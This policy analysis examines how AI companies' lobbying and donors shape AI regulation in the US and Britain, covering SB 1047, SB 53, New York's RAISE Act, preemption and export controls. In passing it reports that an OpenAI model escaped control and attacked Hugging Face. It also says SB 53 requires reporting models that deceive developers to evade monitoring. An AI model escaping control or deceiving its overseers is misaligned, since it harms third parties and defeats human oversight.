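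The AI Security Institute is as dependent on AI companies as it was before it moved to the Cabinet Office, because it gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the developers. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute said in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

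In October Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also admitted that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any such arrangement would last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This dependence may give the developers influence that would not appear in lists of meetings, because ministers may hesitate to upset companies whose models they need to test. The September episode is not evidence that the companies have used this influence, since the request to withhold models came from Washington.

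## Has money changed which AI risks policymakers talk about?

Money has given some AI risks more advocates, but the evidence doesn't show that it changed which risks policymakers put on their agendas. Critics of the safety donors say talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, lost jobs and privacy. Critics of the industry say its money makes safety rules look like a threat to innovation or to America's lead over China.

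### The distraction argument

In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Washington Post made a similar complaint a week later, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment that disputes the editorial. Critics who apply this argument to money point to the donor network around Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. If donors pay for fellows and analysts who worry about extinction, officials may hear more about rogue AI and less about biased hiring software. Some critics add that this suits technology companies, presumably because a speculative future danger doesn't require them to change the products they sell now.

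The same donors also fund journalism. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian and pays their salaries. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving. The fellowship grew from seven reporters in 2024 to 16 in 2025. But many of the stories that the newspaper lists are about present harms, such as deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, leaks of sensitive data and the energy use of data centres, so they would not help a donor who wanted to distract readers from those harms. Tarbell says that donors have no control over what the fellows write.

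### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

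The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi give no result for that study.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
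| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and the effect remained after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In June, all groups still rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a large fall among the Americans in that study but not a small one. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, while the critics worry about years of coverage.

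Extinction may not be a good subject for a donor who wants to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and that their own message testing supports this.

### Why legislators may differ from the public

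Money could change which AI risks Congress discusses without changing public opinion. Someone answering a survey can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a congressional committee has to choose which ones to spend time on. If it has time for six hearings on AI in a year and its staff devote four to bioweapons and rogue models, only two remain for discrimination, privacy and jobs, even if voters care about those as much as ever. Legislators also take advice from fellows, lobbyists and think tanks that most voters never meet.

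Policymakers can also take up a new risk without dropping older ones. If Congress held three hearings on discrimination before the safety donors arrived, then three on discrimination and six on catastrophic risk afterwards, discrimination's share would fall from all of the hearings to a third, even though the number of hearings on it hadn't changed. To tell whether a new risk has displaced older ones, researchers would have to sort hearings, bills and witnesses by the risk they dealt with, and compare the numbers as well as the shares. Counts of narratives in news reports can't replace this, because they measure what journalists write.

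There is better evidence about what researchers and companies pay attention to. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched papers from leading AI conferences and technical documents from seven developers for words connected with different risks. Discrimination and hate speech remained one of the two main safety topics in the papers, along with false information. Papers on malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, were much rarer. Only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with mental health or the loss of human skills.

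So concern about catastrophe doesn't seem to have pushed discrimination out of AI research, though the study doesn't cover legislatures. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies work on discrimination partly because the law already covers it. If they are right, laws help determine which risks people discuss, as well as being shaped by that discussion.

### Innovation and the race with China

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies have recast regulation as a barrier to innovation. Its example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of the largest models. AI Now says the industry had been happy for government to follow its expertise on safety, but much of it fought hard against even this narrow bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

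A common objection to such bills is that there is too little evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this objection to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more research, which delayed regulation for years. It quotes Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new rules until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The paper also reports that five of the 17 researchers behind a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

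Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many people who ask for more evidence have no such ties, and the request is reasonable when a danger really is speculative. They propose that governments pass rules that produce evidence, for example by making companies document and report what they find. The proposal is also a way to test people's motives, since someone who sincerely wants more evidence has little reason to oppose it.

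Some opponents of SB 1047 borrowed the distraction argument. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress complained in a letter to Newsom that the bill put a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". They also worried about its effect on American competitiveness. Opponents of rules on present harms can also demand evidence. Jacob Helberg, discussing the Trump administration's priorities, said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Safety donors are therefore not the only possible reason discrimination has lost ground as a policy concern in Washington.

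The argument about China depends on four claims:

1. The rule would slow American developers down.
2. China would not accept a similar burden.
3. The American lead is small enough for the delay to matter.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

David Sacks made the first two in August 2026, when he said a federal agency for AI would create "long queues" of models waiting for approval and that China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content. That weakens the second claim but doesn't refute it, because labelling a video is much less burdensome than waiting for permission to release a model. The strength of the argument varies from rule to rule. A queue for approval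 could delay a release by months, while publishing a required safety plan would take a large company very little time.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the fourth claim. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries can gain security by dismantling safety oversight, and argues that national security needs stronger rules for AI. If two countries drop their safeguards for fear of each other, both may end up with more dangerous systems and no lasting lead.

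Companies that want stricter rules also talk about the race with China. In its 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic called for "decisive action to maintain technological leadership", including tighter controls on chip exports, according to Semafor. The race can be used to argue for restricting chip exports or for leaving models unregulated, so a politician who mentions China has not necessarily adopted any particular donor's views.

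The AI industry has paid people to argue that the United States must win the AI race with China, since the industry-funded group Leading the Future lists winning that race among its aims. But the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in 2022, three years before the group began its campaigns. Many members of Congress would worry about China even if no AI company had ever given them anything.

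### How safety testing can delay a law

Companies can also influence the debate through their safety work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that technical safety measures can steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that people can write software to reduce the burden the law places on them. Wu distinguished avoiding an existing law from changing it, which is done mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge add that technology can also help to change the law.

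One of their examples is AI evaluations, the tests that measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. They describe a loop:

1. A company promises to add safeguards if its tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. It presents the tests as rigorous enough to rely on.
2. When legislators propose binding rules, the company says the science of testing is too new for detailed law.
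3. Governments, universities and companies put money into improving the tests.
4. Their involvement makes the tests look more credible, so the company's voluntary promise seems a good enough substitute for a law.

In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the newness of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI also called the science "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. Yew and Judge write that Britain's AI institute often does not publish its results or say whether companies acted on them. The public may then be reassured by tests it can't examine.

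The company's two claims can both be true. A test can be good enough for a developer to spot problems with a model but too crude for deciding whether the developer has broken the law. Yew and Judge partly accept this, since they say they are not arguing that the technologies fail to protect people.

Anthropic's later conduct also doesn't fit the loop well. In 2025 it supported SB 53, a binding California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, and Amodei has since proposed legislation that includes testing and independent audits. Yew and Judge could answer that SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish the kind of document that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written voluntarily. Better evidence would be whether companies accept rules that dictate which tests they must run and what counts as passing.

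### From safety to security

Both governments have taken the word "safety" out of the names of the institutes that test frontier models.

| Date | Country | New name | Likely or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain | AI Security Institute | To reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications |
| June 2025 | United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | To support innovation while keeping AI secure |
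| By November 2026 | United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Probably Trump's order that agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" |

Britain launched its institute in November 2023 to explore "all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. When Peter Kyle renamed it on 14 February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said its work "won't change". Ten days later, in the statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere.

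Kyle may have been right about the team's daily work, but the government had dropped social harms from the institute's stated aims. The aims still covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and in his later statement Kyle still mentioned possible danger from "the models themselves". The AI Now Institute saw the change as a turn towards defence.

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations" had been justified on national security grounds for too long. His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help industry develop voluntary standards and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, but also to keep testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Carvao (2025) read the centre's new name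 as a turn from reducing long-term risk to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, instead welcomed the survival of the centre's core mission.

Trump's election best explains the American change. He had revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship was a familiar Republican one. Technology donors may have helped Trump win or encouraged him to favour light rules, but his officials had political reasons of their own to drop a Biden-era name.

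The American election might explain the British change. A British election is a weaker explanation, because Labour had already been in power for seven months. Kyle announced the new name at a security conference in Munich, less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration, and later praised American companies for taking security risks seriously. The timing suggests a link, but neither official statement gives the American election as a reason.

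Donors' influence explains less of the change. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want "safety" removed from the name, since it talks about safety more than most of its rivals, although the government announced its agreement with the company on the same day as the new name. The outcome suited safety donors in one respect, because catastrophic risks stayed on the institute's list while bias came off it, but it suited defence officials just as well.

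Events have mattered more since then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face. Representative Jay Obernolte told a hearing that the incident "underscores the urgency" of the American centre's work, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But the attack gave him a stronger argument for measures he already supported. A House committee had unanimously approved his bill to write the centre into law a month earlier, and he had proposed raising its annual funding to $100 million in an amendment he then withdrew.

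A government can also change the discussion by withholding information. In June, the Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. With less public testing, legislators have to rely more on what companies tell them about the risks.

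### "Regulatory capture" as an accusation

In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", 404 Media reported. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

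Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic had supported SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei then replied that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

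The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups. Under Stigler's theory, an established company will seek rules that keep small rivals out, but SB 53 exempts them. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the law clearly covers it. The law could still help Anthropic a little against any large competitor that had done less safety work. Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" is harder to believe, because dozens of states were considering AI laws for reasons that included children's safety and discrimination.

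The two men returned to the dispute in August 2026. Sacks said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download, while addressing their particular risks. Those rules could help Anthropic more than SB 53 does, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and a strict rule on open ones would burden its competitors, but judging that would require a specific proposal.

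Opponents of regulation can also gain from calling a bill regulatory capture. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz, for example, both had investments that stricter rules might hurt. People who distrust large companies are especially likely to worry about capture, so the accusation may turn them against a rule that the largest companies would otherwise have to obey. If it defeats a useful law, the result may be closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which industry gets rules weakened.

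None of this means Sacks is insincere, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't mean Amodei is. But anyone worried about regulatory capture in general should object when companies get rules removed as well as when they get rules written.

### When a company warns about its own product

When a company warns that its AI is dangerous, it can also be advertising how powerful the AI is. One way to tell sincere belief from self-interest is to look for things the company would do if it believed its warnings but probably would not do otherwise.

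Suppose a sincere company would support a law like SB 53 nine times out of ten, and a self-interested company would do so six times out of ten because the law costs it little. Support for the law multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). Suppose also that a sincere company would give up a large contract over its principles half the time, and a self-interested one would do so one time in ten. Giving up the contract multiplies the odds by five. These numbers are invented, but a company's choice is generally stronger evidence of its motives when the company stands to lose more money by it.

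Anthropic has been willing to lose revenue to keep some of its commitments. It refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models, including mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration blacklisted it in February 2026. Amodei told CBS that crossing those lines would be "contrary to American values", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon had awarded the company a two-year agreement worth $200 million. This was only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, but being blacklisted can cost a company much more than one contract. Amodei also says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Neither decision was about the risk of human extinction.

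Two other pieces of evidence about Anthropic's motives are weaker than they look. Its prospectus for a stock market listing included "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. A company selling shares has a reason not to frighten investors, but its lawyers also have a reason to list every conceivable danger, in case shareholders sue. When Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of its products. A policy that requires no sacrifice when a company adopts it is little evidence of the company's motives until a test result forces the company to delay something.

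OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August 2026. These pauses were expensive in a competitive industry, but they followed a public embarrassment, so OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public.

Warnings that make a product look bad are also more convincing than warnings that make it look powerful. A model that could design a weapon sounds more impressive than one that makes its users lonely or less able to think for themselves. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the seven developers' documents from 2022 to 2025 gave little attention to addiction and the loss of skills. They also point out that companies have no apparent financial incentive to encourage people to use their products less.

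## Which AI rules changed after companies lobbied?

California dropped independent audits from its AI safety bill and cut the maximum fine by 90% to answer objections from opponents, mainly business groups. Nvidia regained permission to sell advanced chips to China after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, raised the matter with President Trump in person. These are the clearest cases of AI rules changing the way companies wanted. But the Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI, and the Trump administration twice took action against Anthropic in 2026, when the company's lobbying reached a record high.

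### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. It wanted the state to let developers write their own plans, and to make them share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. A committee amended the bill in August, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the result was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. The table shows what happened to some of its requests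 in that bill and in SB 53, which California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers | No such division |
| Let companies decide what goes in their safety plans | Partly | Yes |
| Share liability when a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Yes | No |
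| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No | Yes |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to check their customers | No | Yes |

The August changes are clearly linked to Anthropic's letter. Legislators made some of them within weeks, and Wiener said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. The letter's link to SB 53 is weaker, because other companies had similar complaints and an expert group Newsom appointed had since recommended more transparency. SB 53 also leaves out something Anthropic had called essential. The company warned in its August letter that, under transparency rules alone, developers could adopt very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval.

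Other companies opposed SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. It also cited the opposition of Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and other Democrats in Congress. Nidumolu reported for Reuters that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the governor to veto the bill (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

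Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that he disagreed with people who said California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. He also pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor has reason to protect such an industry even without lobbying.

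A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also targets the largest models and puts its main duties on the richest companies. So the focus on large models was probably not his decisive objection to SB 1047. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 relies on disclosure and can't stop a company from releasing a model, which may have mattered more to him. He may have preferred that approach himself, or he may have been responding to the companies.

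### SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". They include:

- dropping independent audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030;
- raising the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million a year;
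- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- letting companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view;
- taking away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

At least one change made the law stricter. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the final law sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries. The earlier version already gave companies 15 days to report incidents, so that deadline wasn't a last-minute concession.

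The analysis names no AI developer among the bill's opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators changed it. OpenAI is a partner of Chamber of Progress, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). A developer can therefore benefit from a trade group's opposition without opposing a bill in its own name. However, nothing published shows that OpenAI asked for these cuts.

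Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. The company spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to an investigation by San Francisco Public Press (2026). The reporters could not find out who asked for each change, because Wiener did not respond to their records request and the legislature refused to release the documents. California law lets legislators keep their correspondence private.

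In one public request, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom on 11 August to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just committed itself to both.

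The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives OpenAI much less than it asked for. California's emergency services office may accept a federal standard in place of the state's, but only for reporting incidents, and only if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A company that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law. The European code can't be used as a substitute, and companies must still publish a safety framework.

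The Public Press is mostly right that late changes turned the bill from an early warning system into a way of documenting disasters. A company has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) or a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. But it has to report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody has been harmed.

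### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home during dinner and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill and had three full-time staff. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, among other things, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, another watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston. Johnston said the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

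OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk at the time. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had supported Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing the group. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

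Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about its funding. OpenAI's request for Calvin's communications about a state bill is harder to justify, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and restructuring. Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation and said Musk did not fund Encode. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

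Calvin said in October that Encode had refused to hand over any documents and had heard nothing more. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53 from becoming law, and Calvin waited until Newsom had signed it before speaking out in detail. The subpoenas may still have discouraged other small groups from criticising OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with text taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, won back some of their provisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December under an agreement to rewrite it, and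 a bill to make the changes followed on 6 January. The rewrite was final by April, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site.

The table compares the two New York versions with the California bills. It draws on the committee's analysis and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as rewritten |
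|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models costing over $100m to train | Developers with revenue over $500m | Developers spending over $100m on computing | Developers with revenue over $500m |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |

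Using revenue as the threshold helps well-funded start-ups that spend heavily on computing but sell little. New York's shorter deadline improves on California's, though New York also adopted California's narrower definition of an incident. New York's financial regulator got the power to write further rules, a power no Californian agency has under SB 53.

Gounardes told the Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the bill, and Leading the Future began its campaign against Bores. Donors on both sides gave to Governor Hochul while she was deciding on the bill. Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her in October that brought in nearly $250,000 from a crowd that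 included AI experts and software engineers.

Hochul had other reasons to copy California. Matching laws are easier for companies to follow, and eight days before she signed, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The public does not seem to have been asking for the bill to be weakened, since the Public Press cites polling in which 84% of New Yorkers supported it. A grant from the Tarbell Center, whose largest donor is Coefficient Giving, helped pay for the Public Press investigation.

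Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had influenced both states' laws. It described Lehane's strategy as "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules that become a national standard in practice. The result in New York fits this strategy well, but no published letter shows OpenAI asking Hochul for California's text.

### The audits return

In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, a provision that California had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, according to news coverage collected by Encode. The law takes effect in January 2027.

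OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a month after its models had attacked Hugging Face. It wanted the law to require developers to improve their cybersecurity and to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had told Newsom a year earlier that large companies could absorb compliance costs that small ones often could not.

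That danger is limited as long as the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would grow if legislators extended them to smaller developers. Kimura accepted that OpenAI's proposals might both help the company and be necessary for safety.

### Preemption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state rules, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it from Trump's tax and spending bill.

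The senators were less united than they appear from the margin. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, had negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican. When she withdrew her support, the proposal was certain to fail, and Cruz voted to remove it too. The vote was still a clear defeat for the companies that wanted the moratorium. Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's safety groups had all campaigned against it.

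Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from some states. Bloomberg Government noted that companies could point to the order as evidence of their growing influence. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and only an act of Congress would give companies a lasting national standard.

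In March 2026 the White House published a framework for such an act. It asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI but to keep some others, including those that protect children. Members of both parties discussed a bill in the House, and campaigners collected more than 3,800 signatures to urge one Democratic negotiator, Lori Trahan, not to sponsor it. By the autumn Congress had not overridden the state laws, and Illinois had added another.

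### The AI Action Plan

The White House asked for public comments before it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The table compares the plan with some of the main requests OpenAI and Anthropic made in their March 2025 submissions.

| Request | Company | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI | Partly: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds |
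| A right to train models on copyrighted material | OpenAI | Not included |
| Government testing of models for national security risks | Anthropic | Included |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Partly: better enforcement and fewer loopholes |
| Faster construction of data centres and power supplies | Both | Included |
| More use of AI in government | Both | Included |

The two companies did best where they agreed with each other and with Trump. He had promised to expand energy production and beat China well before they wrote to him, so the plan would probably have favoured data centres even without their submissions. The Biden administration had started federal testing of models before Anthropic's request, although Trump's officials could have ended it.

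Copyright is a more useful test of the companies' influence, because a powerful group opposed what they wanted. The plan left copyright out. At its launch, Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from, but his remark did not change the law.

### Nvidia's chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction and met Trump in July. Days later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue from the sales and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%.

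In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. That month lawmakers also dropped proposed restrictions on such sales from the annual defence bill, Bloomberg Government reported.

This case shows an unusually direct link between a company's request and a policy change, because the president himself described the bargaining. But Trump had other influences besides Huang. David Sacks argued that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and the administration was negotiating with China over trade and supplies of rare earth metals.

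Nvidia spent only about a tenth as much as Meta on lobbying in the quarter before the July reversal. Access to the president probably mattered far more than money, and lobbying reports wouldn't include much about a meeting between Huang and Trump.

### Action against Anthropic

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, during their dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic had more success in court than through lobbying, but its victory was only partial. In August a federal court in California ruled that another such designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one, and it still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

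The Commerce Department's export controls followed in June. Axios reported that the company's lobbyists contacted Congress, the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department that quarter. The lobbying filings don't give the dates of these contacts, so the lobbyists may have made some of them to negotiate after the controls took effect.

OpenAI also faced government delays in releasing a model that quarter, even though its president had helped fund Leading the Future. Lobbying money and political donations do not guarantee good treatment when officials see a company's models as a security problem.

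### The White House accord

In May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order that would have required government testing and approval before companies released new models. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested that such a system might violate free speech. Some supporters of AI regulation also had doubts. Helen Toner, then interim director of CSET, said outside experts would have to wait longer to examine powerful models that companies already had.

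The accord that companies signed with Trump on 29 September was voluntary. According to Reuters, the six companies that met Trump's AI task force on 3 December have until the end of the month to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Voluntary commitments suit the companies better than a system of government approval. They also suit a president who opposes most regulation, and no published record shows which terms the companies asked for. The accord is more demanding than SB 53 in one respect, because it includes auditors. The effect of the audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they can publish it.

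### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

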